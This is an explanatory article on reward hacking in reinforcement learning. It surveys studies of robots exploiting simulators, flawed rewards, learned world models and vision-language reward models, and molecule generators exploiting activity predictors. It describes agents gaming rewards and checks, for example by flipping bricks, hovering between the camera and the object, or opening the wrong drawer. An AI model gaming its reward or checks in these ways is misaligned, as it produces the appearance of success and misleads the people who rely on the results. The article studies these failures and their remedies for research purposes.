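Potential-based shaping cannot correct a flawed reward because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the original reward increases with the height of a brick's bottom face, flipping the brick remains the best policy under any potential. Designers also add many terms to robot rewards, such as penalties for jerky movement, to express real preferences. These terms are meant to change the best policy, so they cannot be potential-based.

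Popov and colleagues found a way to avoid shaping. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. The simple stacking reward was then enough, and every training run succeeded within the equivalent of an hour on 16 robots. However, the method needs a person or another policy that can already do the task, at least in part.

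### How experts write rewards

Most practitioners write rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 of them, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, write rewards this way for an hour.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

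A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry would have specified the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants shaped the reward. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the true task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to equally good behaviour. Only 47 percent did so in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners, so the other 53 percent specified the wrong task.

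The main cause was that participants rated each state separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the order of the ratings seems sensible. The food could be nine steps away in this participant's grid, and the agent has only about a 39 percent chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty. Once it is both hungry and thirsty, every step gives −1. Training adds up rewards over time, and only 30 percent of participants said anything to suggest they had considered this.

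Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission under some standard algorithm. One person chose a reward that scored about 1,000 over one that scored about 138,000 with the same algorithm. In a separate computation, changing only the discount factor almost completely reshuffled the ranking of 5,196 rewards. A designer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to redesign the reward.

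This was one toy task with a one-hour limit. Engineers on a real project have longer to notice mistakes, but they also have to set many more than four numbers. The difficulty may not be specific to rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people with no AI training to specify simple behaviour, either as a goal to reach or as a reward. The participants were about equally accurate with both, though they strongly preferred goals.

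### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant for rewards like these. The agent does not treat the written reward as the goal. It treats the reward as evidence about the goal, from a designer who had particular training environments in mind. By Bayes' rule,

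P(goal | reward) ∝ P(reward | goal, training environment) × P(goal).

The first factor on the right is large if, in the training environment, the written reward leads to behaviour that serves the goal well.

In an invented example, a delivery robot's reward covers parcels and distance but not flower beds. A shortcut through a flower bed would save 0.5 points in distance but do 4 points of damage if the owner cares about flowers. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the owner caring. If the training course had no flower beds, the designer would have written the same reward either way, so the probability stays at 50%. The expected damage is then 2 points, which is more than the 0.5 saved, so the robot goes around.

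Now suppose the course did have flower beds. A designer who cared about them would probably have seen the damage and added a penalty. If such a designer forgets the penalty 10 percent of the time, and one who doesn't care leaves it out 90 percent of the time, a missing penalty lowers the chance that the owner cares to 10 percent. The expected damage is then 0.4, so the shortcut is worth taking. A robot that maximised the written reward would take the shortcut in both cases.

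The method works only if the right goal is among the candidates. If nobody considered that an owner might care about flower beds, the robot won't be uncertain about them and will have no reason to be careful around them. The method also requires working out how robots would behave under many possible rewards, which takes a lot of computation when a policy must be trained for each one.

### Language models that write reward code

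Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, and asked it for a reward function written in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates, and the system trained a policy on each and measured its success. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a summary of how the value of each part had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, the system trained up to 400 policies for each task.

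The resulting rewards did at least as well as rewards written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly when trained with these rewards on a sequence of progressively harder tasks.

Eureka still needs someone to write the measure of success, which for the two-handed tasks was a yes-or-no test of completion. GPT-4 only has to find a dense reward that leads to success on that test. Because Eureka picks the best of many candidates by their results on the test, as in best-of-*n* sampling, it will favour a candidate that trains a policy to exploit a flaw in the test or the simulator. Ma and colleagues also used the test to report their results, so they would have counted such a policy as a success.

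Later work has mostly tried to get more out of each training run. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of candidate rewards and builds new ones from those that score well. For robot navigation, EvoNav (2026) rejects weak candidates with quick checks on recorded movements before it trains any policies. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that an earlier kind of search wasted 77 percent of its 684 candidates, which neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. The paper's system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent the full record of past attempts and lets it decide what to read and what to try next. On ten two-handed tasks, ARBO's success rate was 29.9 percent above the average of earlier methods given the same number of attempts. The agent cannot run the scoring program or change past results, so it cannot raise its score by tampering with them.

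Reward code may also be a poor way to describe movement. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, used GPT-6 Astra to train four robots on 19 tasks, such as a handstand by a small robot gorilla. In one condition, the model could revise only the reward. In another, it first wrote a reference motion for the policy to imitate, and could later revise both the motion and the reward. The researchers then asked 57 people to rate the results, which is a better check than the training reward. The average rating was 2.10 with rewards alone and 3.97 with reference motions. The reward-only search was much smaller than Eureka's, with two rounds of two candidates, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of reference motions. But when the researchers let GPT-6 Astra choose the method, it wrote reference motions for 16 of the 19 tasks.

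### Faults in simulators and hardware

Faults in the simulator let the hide-and-seek agents ride on boxes and push ramps through walls, and a better reward would not have stopped them. Sometimes the problem is instead a wrong assumption by the researchers. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Batra and colleagues looked for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to move. Batra's team classified each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. They had assumed that no gait could keep the feet off the ground almost all the time, but the robot immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The height rule was meant to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it had also excluded every gait of this kind.

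A system trained on real hardware has no simulator to exploit, but it can exploit its physical surroundings. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded any output signal, the right frequency, and steadiness over a sample of two thousandths of a second. Some circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over such a short sample to score well. The circuits would presumably have stopped working if the computers had been switched off.

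An exploit fails outside training if it depends on something that exists only in training. A real robot cannot ride a box by pushing on itself, because it needs something else to push against. But a real arm can turn a brick over, and would earn the same mistaken reward for doing so. Tests on hardware therefore reveal exploits that rely on false physics, but may miss those that rely on a bad reward.

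Many simulator exploits depend on a simulated property, such as a particular amount of friction or a motor that responds instantly, rather than on an outright bug. Engineers counter these with domain randomisation, which varies such properties between training attempts. Training then maximises the policy's average reward over many slightly different simulators. Suppose an exploit earns 10 in a tenth of the simulators and nothing in the rest, while walking earns 6 in all of them. The exploit averages 1, so training favours walking.

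Randomisation works only on properties that the engineers vary. If every version of the simulator lets agents push themselves through the air, changing the friction won't help. Very wide variation also makes the task harder, because one policy must cope with every version. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a successor to Eureka called DrEureka uses language models to automate the choice of ranges. Randomisation isn't always necessary, though. Li, He and colleagues trained the policies for their 3D-printed gorilla robot with fixed friction and no random pushes by default, and it could still walk and wave.

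### Learned simulators

Some engineers now train policies inside a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. This saves wear on real robots and avoids writing a physics simulator by hand. But a policy can exploit the network's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did, and engineers cannot fix those errors by correcting a line of code.

Robot policies also exploit errors in learned simulators. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid was supposed to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy instead moved the hand into a lifting pose, which made the learned simulator predict that the box had jumped into its grasp. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes several training runs in which policies came to rely on actions that were useless or nonsensical in reality but earned high reward in the learned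 simulator.

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a visually convincing simulator may still rank policies in the wrong order. The survey recommends checking whether policies that do better in the simulator also do better on the real robot. The most demanding test it describes is to optimise a policy against the simulator and see whether the policy finds exploits.

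One defence is to use the simulator only for short predictions, before errors build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some practical support. It predicts a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again from what happened. On a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual rewards differed little. That task is much simpler than grasping objects, where contact makes prediction harder. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how much of each predicted video is likely to be invented, so that training can give less weight to doubtful ones.

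Better data addresses the simulator's errors directly. *PlayWorld* let robots handle objects on their own to collect varied examples of contact, and policies trained in the resulting simulator improved on real robots too. In the case of the humanoid and the box, researchers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, and the box did not jump into its hand. They retrained the simulator on recordings of these failed attempts, and it stopped predicting the jump.

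## Robot rewards read from camera images

A simulator records where every object is, so a hand-written reward can use the exact height of a brick. With a real robot, the only evidence of success is often a camera image, which a person or a model has to judge. In the 2017 experiment, people did the judging, and a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and the object.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method, which OpenAI developed with DeepMind. The policy starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward model to these choices, trains the policy on that model, and asks for more comparisons where the model is least certain. In the usual version of the fit, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

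1 / (1 + exp(*R*B − *R*A)),

where *R*A and *R*B are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The method suits tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. When the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, the resulting flip was less elegant.

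The formula also suggests why the claw learned to hover. If people cannot tell hovering from grasping, they will pick each about half the time, so the best fit gives both the same reward, and hovering is much easier to learn. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake. Once someone noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

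### Models that score video

Having people judge a physical robot's attempts is laborious, because training can take hundreds of attempts and each new task needs new judgments. Hand-written rewards avoid this work but break easily. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward that detects whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image. Many researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, which can compare a video of an attempt with a written instruction and return a score. In principle, one model could supply the reward for any task that can be described in a sentence.

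Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two reward models that score a whole attempt from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. They chose a five-level score after trying several kinds of learned reward in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse.

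The main difficulty was a shortage of failures. Large collections of robot video consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which do little to teach a model to give any score but 5. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by having language models write new instructions that the robot in a video had carried out only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The researchers also cut videos off before the robot had finished, and added real attempts, many of them failures, that people had already scored. When they left out the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error on a human-checked benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The larger model's error was 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models they compared.

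They then used the larger model to train a physical WidowX arm on two new tasks. For comparison, they trained the arm with rewards from a person and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robot scenes. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
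| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came within two trials of the human judge on the drawer task. On the monkey task, it was well behind the human judge but far ahead of the Gemini model.

Lee and colleagues describe three attempts that the Gemini model misjudged. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It gave another 5 when the monkey was still hanging in the air above the towel. When asked to describe the video of the shut drawer, the model wrote that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual course of such an action from partial evidence. They think such errors also help explain why RoboReward falls short of a human judge.

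### Rewards that come too early

A general vision-language model can fail more completely when it supplies the reward without being adapted to the task. Gumbsch and colleagues used one, Qwen3-VL, to judge, yes or no, whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded. The model often answered yes as soon as the arm had picked up the nut, so a policy could get the reward without going near the peg.

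Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the instruction. It starts from a few expert demonstrations, three for each simulated task, with labels that mark when the task is complete. Cutting each demonstration at every time step produces many clips, most of which end too early to count as a success. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction along with examples that the first model misjudged, and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it increases

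(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

The weights are so unequal because a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour, while a missed success only makes the reward rarer. On a task of moving a can, the rewritten instruction cut false positives from 26.1 percent of unfinished clips to none, but it also cut the share of successes accepted from 100 to 68.8 percent. The objective still rose from 0.749 to 1.007.

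This objective also has a loophole. An instruction that makes the model answer no to everything scores 1, almost the maximum of 1.01. Searches that found such an instruction usually got stuck there, so the researchers ran ten searches for each task and kept the best result.

The winning instructions detailed what success looks like, for instance by describing the nut as a gray circular object. Some descriptions were false, such as calling a blue stick a "red stick", apparently because the model perceived it that way when the gripper was next to it. Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained with a hand-written success test. RoboReward, which the researchers did not adapt, produced no successes on four tasks from one of the simulated benchmarks, perhaps because it was trained on videos of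 real robots.

A perfect score on the demonstration clips is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts made the demonstrations, so the failures among the clips only show tasks that are not yet finished, and none shows a robot skilfully doing the wrong thing. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction tuned to so few demonstrations may stop working if the visual conditions change.

### Acting on the wrong object

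In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RoboReward to train a physical arm and found that it often gave the top score when the arm did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. The score also determined when an attempt was over, so these attempts ended early and training reinforced the mistake.

Robometer, a model by Liang and colleagues, estimates after each frame how far the robot has got and how likely it is that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one follows the instruction better. For an expert demonstration of *T* frames, the progress target at frame *t* is *t*/*T*. Failed attempts have no obvious target, because progress may rise and then fall, so Liang and colleagues used them only in comparisons, where a successful attempt at the same instruction should rank higher. They also rewound videos to show progress being undone,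 and paired videos with instructions for other tasks, for which the correct progress is zero. The training set contained over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot.

One test of Robometer measured how well its final scores ranked failed, partial and complete attempts. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. In unfamiliar scenes, a version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. In 45 minutes of training on one task, Robometer raised a physical arm's success rate from 20 to 85 percent, while RoboReward reached 55 percent.

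Pairing a video with the wrong instruction was meant to make the model's score depend on the instruction. But a model can pass most of these tests by distinguishing a drawer from a cup, without learning to distinguish between two drawers.

### A failure that passes both checks

Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure. They took these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models did not receive, so the counts served as a held-out check.

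The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The researchers then trained copies of it with different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per training run. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
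| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under true completion is well within the margin of error, so the training method and the task do not explain the other rises. The published recipe penalizes the robot for every time step and ends the attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73 percent of successes.

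The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent and the completion policies in 10.0 percent. Success rose under both rewards, from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with completion. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a wide 95 percent interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but the interval excludes zero.

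Developers commonly make two checks before they trust a reward model, and Robometer passed both. It separated successes from failures, and the policy trained with it succeeded more often as training proceeded.

The usual measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850. But those attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, mostly ones in which the robot achieved little. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds, weighted by their numbers:

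(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

Robometer was excellent at recognising when a robot had made no progress, but barely better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. Its overall AUROC could hardly have revealed this weakness, because so many of the failures were easy to recognise. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its AUROC would still have been about .76.

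Success rose for a related reason. Successes scored .64 on average and wrong-object failures .61, while the average over all attempts was .32. Under the KL formula, moderate optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Here a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so both outcomes became more common and attempts that achieved little became rarer. Individual test attempts from a second starting policy showed the same pattern when compared before and after training. Over five training runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

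The researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer's score responded to. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, and those that opened the top one scored 0.60. The score depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

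Stronger optimisation eventually lowers the success rate enough for a developer watching it to notice the problem. In a more restricted experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training only selected among 24 patterns of random noise that the policy turned into movements. With one training method, the robot went from 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts to 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures. The effect depends on the setting. In the restricted experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 combinations of task, reward and training run, and in none of the six drawer runs that used an older reward model called LIV.

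### Predicting the failure before training

The explanation uses only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before any training. In a new task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the usual alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for these two outcomes. Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions, which favored the decoy whenever it was there.

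| Arrangement | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | .55 | .67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | .73 | .52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | .67 | about .45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

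All three predictions were right. In the third arrangement, the robot trained with both decoys, and Robometer's low scores for blue stacks outweighed the higher scores it gave to stacks in the second position. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement.

A developer can also use this prediction to check a proposed reward. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, scores it with the reward and compares the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts, a small fraction of one training run. The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and in seven of them it was done before training. A person can label the videos when there is no simulator. But the developer has to anticipate the wrong-object failure and work out which attempts it would replace.

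### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts trouble, the obvious repairs do not work. Milder optimisation only slows the increase. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction makes the ranking worse, since successes score higher under the wrong instruction. Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on this rule reduced its successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

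The researchers solved this by editing the video. After each simulated attempt, the system restores the saved state for each frame, returns every object not named in the task to its starting position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the edited video shows the robot pulling at nothing and the cabinet as it was at the start. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27.

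Training on the edited frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points, with no clear increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks no longer occurred and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

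Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore earlier states, so it can improve a physical robot only if the robot's policy trains in simulation. A developer working in simulation could often write a success test instead, and rewarding true completion worked just as well on the drawer task. But re-rendering needs only a list of the objects named in the instruction, while a developer has to write a new success test for each task.

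Resetting the other objects also hides any harm done to them. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the glass would be upright again in the frames that Robometer scores. The experiment showed a milder side effect. After training on edited frames, the robot still pulled out the upper drawer more often, by 4.7 percentage points across all attempts, including successful ones. The increase was 5.0 points under true completion, which also ignores the upper drawer.

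## Molecules designed to satisfy a predictive model

Checking a proposed drug takes much longer than the few seconds a person needs to see whether a robot opened the right drawer. The molecule has to act on its target, usually a protein in the body, but it also has to be safe, reach the right tissue and survive there long enough to work. Chemists first have to work out how to make it. Biologists then measure its effects on proteins, cells and animals, and only trials in people show whether it is safe and effective. Even the early steps usually take months, while a program that designs molecules may need rewards for thousands or millions of candidates.

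Drug designers therefore use predictions as the reward. They train a model to estimate a test result from chemical structure alone, using molecules that laboratories have tested. A second program, called a generator, is the policy and proposes new molecules. Training or search then steers the generator towards molecules with high predicted scores.

A generator rewarded for a predictor's score can move far from the molecules that the predictor learned from. Many predictors receive a molecule as a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which small fragments it contains. Suppose that most of the active molecules in the data share a certain ring, and few of the inactive ones do. The predictor learns to associate the ring with activity. It can't learn from this data that stability matters, because every molecule in it was stable enough for chemists to make and test. A generator that attaches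 the ring to an unstable chain may therefore keep its high score.

### Three classifiers for one property

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for this kind of failure without a laboratory. They took three sets of molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of test results, each for a different target protein. They split each set at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers to predict activity:

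- The reward classifier learned from one half, and its score was the reward.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active. If 80 of 100 trees vote yes, the score is 0.8. Chemists usually treat classifiers like these three as interchangeable, so a molecule that scores well on one should score well on the others.

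Renz and colleagues tried three generators. One mutated and recombined molecules, one was a neural network that kept retraining on its own best designs, and one searched a numerical map of possible molecules. The reward rose during optimisation, but the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the reward classifier or of the half of the data it had learned from. They suggested stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising. That requires holding back much of the data for the control, which makes the reward classifier less accurate.

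### Disagreement before optimisation

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested this assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the classifiers, then compared the three scores on those molecules. Few of them scored highly, so the researchers added close chemical variants to get steadier estimates.

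The classifiers already disagreed about the molecules with the highest rewards, for which the data control's score differed from the reward by about 0.3 on average in all three datasets. For the protein EGFR, the highest rewards were between 0.5 and 0.6, but the data control scored the same molecules below 0.2. A generator that produced only ordinary molecules with high rewards would therefore show a gap between the two scores too, because choosing the highest scores partly selects for errors that happened to raise them. Gao and colleagues described this regressional effect for reward models.

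Small datasets make such errors likely. For EGFR, each classifier had only about 20 active molecules to learn from.

| Target protein | Molecules | Active molecules |
|---|---|---|
| EGFR, a target of cancer drugs | 842 | 40 |
| DRD2, a dopamine receptor | 842 | 59 |
| JAK2, an enzyme that relays signals in blood cells | 667 | 140 |

Langevin and colleagues then tested whether the original disagreement could account for the whole gap. They divided the range of rewards into 25 bands and, for every generated molecule, drew ten control scores at random from untouched molecules in the same band. These draws show what control scores to expect from ordinary molecules with similar rewards. During optimisation, the actual control scores never fell below the range containing 95 percent of the draws (a tolerance interval), so the original disagreement was enough to explain the gap.

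Renz and colleagues also noticed that the generated molecules resembled the half of the data used to train the reward classifier more than the other half. For EGFR and DRD2, Langevin and colleagues found the same bias in the highest-reward molecules that had not been optimized.

They also built two cases in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three molecules, instead of one, at the end of each branch, so that a single odd molecule could not decide a tree's vote. The second case used a cleaner dataset for the enzyme ALDH1. From 464 molecules, they kept the 173 that shared a common core and formed 64 pairs of similar molecules. They split each pair between the two halves and used the other 45 molecules as the test set. In both cases, the control scores stayed close to the reward throughout optimisation.

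These results weaken Renz and colleagues' explanation but do not refute it. A tolerance interval can be wide enough to hide a real effect of optimisation, and Langevin and colleagues concede that the generators may still have exploited the classifier. The two new cases changed the generators' starting molecules as well as the classifiers, using the untouched molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL. For ALDH1, the pairing put very similar molecules into both halves, so the data control probably shared many of the reward classifier's errors, and a generator can exploit shared errors without creating a gap between the two classifiers' scores.

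Some designs that scored highly on all three classifiers were still chemically poor. The neural network's designs for ALDH1 included repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues treat poor chemistry as largely separate from the gap between scores. But a useless molecule with a high reward is a case of reward hacking even if every other classifier also scores it highly.

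Renz and colleagues showed that a high reward from a classifier that predicts activity is weak evidence that a molecule is active. Langevin and colleagues showed that a developer should compare classifiers on held-out molecules before blaming the generator. The remedy depends on the cause, since an unreliable classifier needs better data and a generator that exploits it needs limits on its search. Neither team made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

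### Staying close to known molecules

One way to limit the search is to keep it inside the predictor's applicability domain, the region of chemical structures where its predictions have a given reliability. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, define this region by similarity to the training data. If two molecules have *a* and *b* fragments and share *c* of them, their Tanimoto similarity is

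*c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 0.5. A candidate is inside the domain if its similarity to the closest training molecule reaches a chosen threshold.

The task was to design molecules that block EGFR, resist breakdown by the body and pass through cell membranes. Each property had its own predictor, with its own training data and therefore its own domain. The system converted each prediction into a rating from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the reward was

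(*v*₁*v*₂*v*₃)^(1/3) inside all three domains, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the three ratings and taking the cube root discourages the generator from sacrificing one property for the others. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.71. If the last rating drops to 0.05, the reward falls to 0.33, although the plain average would still be 0.58.

The thresholds are hard to choose in advance. If they are too strict, the three domains may not overlap, and if they are too loose, the predictions become unreliable. There were 512,000 possible combinations, and testing each one required a complete design run. Yoshizawa and colleagues' system, DyRAMO, tried 40 of them, choosing most based on earlier results. It rated each combination by how strict the thresholds were and how well the best designs scored. This rating reached about 0.38, while random choices stayed between 0 and 0.2. DyRAMO chose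 thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

Within these limits, the generator produced molecules that the model predicted would block half of EGFR's activity at concentrations below 10 nanomolar, a strong effect. The examples shared a core structure with known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the predictions also improved, but the designs looked nothing like known drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking, though distance from the data shows only that the predictions are unreliable, and some of the unfamiliar molecules might work.

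A more convincing test used drugs whose effects were already known. When the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, the system still designed one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, and the system recreated some that laboratories had found to be effective. These held-out measurements can check only the designs that match known molecules, so they do not show how many of the other designs would fail. The generator had also trained on 224,153 ChEMBL entries, which may have included some of the removed molecules.

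Similarity is an imperfect guide to reliability. A similarity threshold does not guard against activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule greatly changes its activity. The thresholds also have to loosen as objectives are added, and in a version with 13 properties, most of the thresholds ended up low. A generator can also stay close to known molecules without designing anything useful. Renz and colleagues showed that a trivial program that made tiny changes to its training molecules outscored all but one of the models on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark for generators.

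For molecules outside the domain, Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest physics-based simulations, which do not depend on past data in the same way. A generator can exploit these too. Docking programs, for example, estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator can raise this estimate by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. The chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

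### A simulated laboratory

The false-positive rate of such designs is expensive to measure, because someone has to make and test them. *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023), from the drug-design software company Iktos, replaces the laboratory with a neural network that returns a value for any molecule. The researchers treated these values as the true test results. They trained ordinary predictors on a small sample, optimised molecules against the predictors, and then used the network to score the best designs. Gao and colleagues had used their gold reward model in much the same way.

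Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had scored very well on standard accuracy tests. Those tests measure accuracy on molecules like the ones in the sample, while optimisation selects unusual ones. The problem is worse with several objectives, because the sample may contain no molecule that meets all of them, and the predictors then have to extrapolate. The simulated values do not follow real chemistry, so the experiment shows how false positives arise but not how common they would be in a real drug project.

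### The verifiers behind ether0

A language model can also design molecules. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. It reads a problem in English, reasons in text and answers with a molecule or a reaction, written in a notation that represents chemical structures as text.

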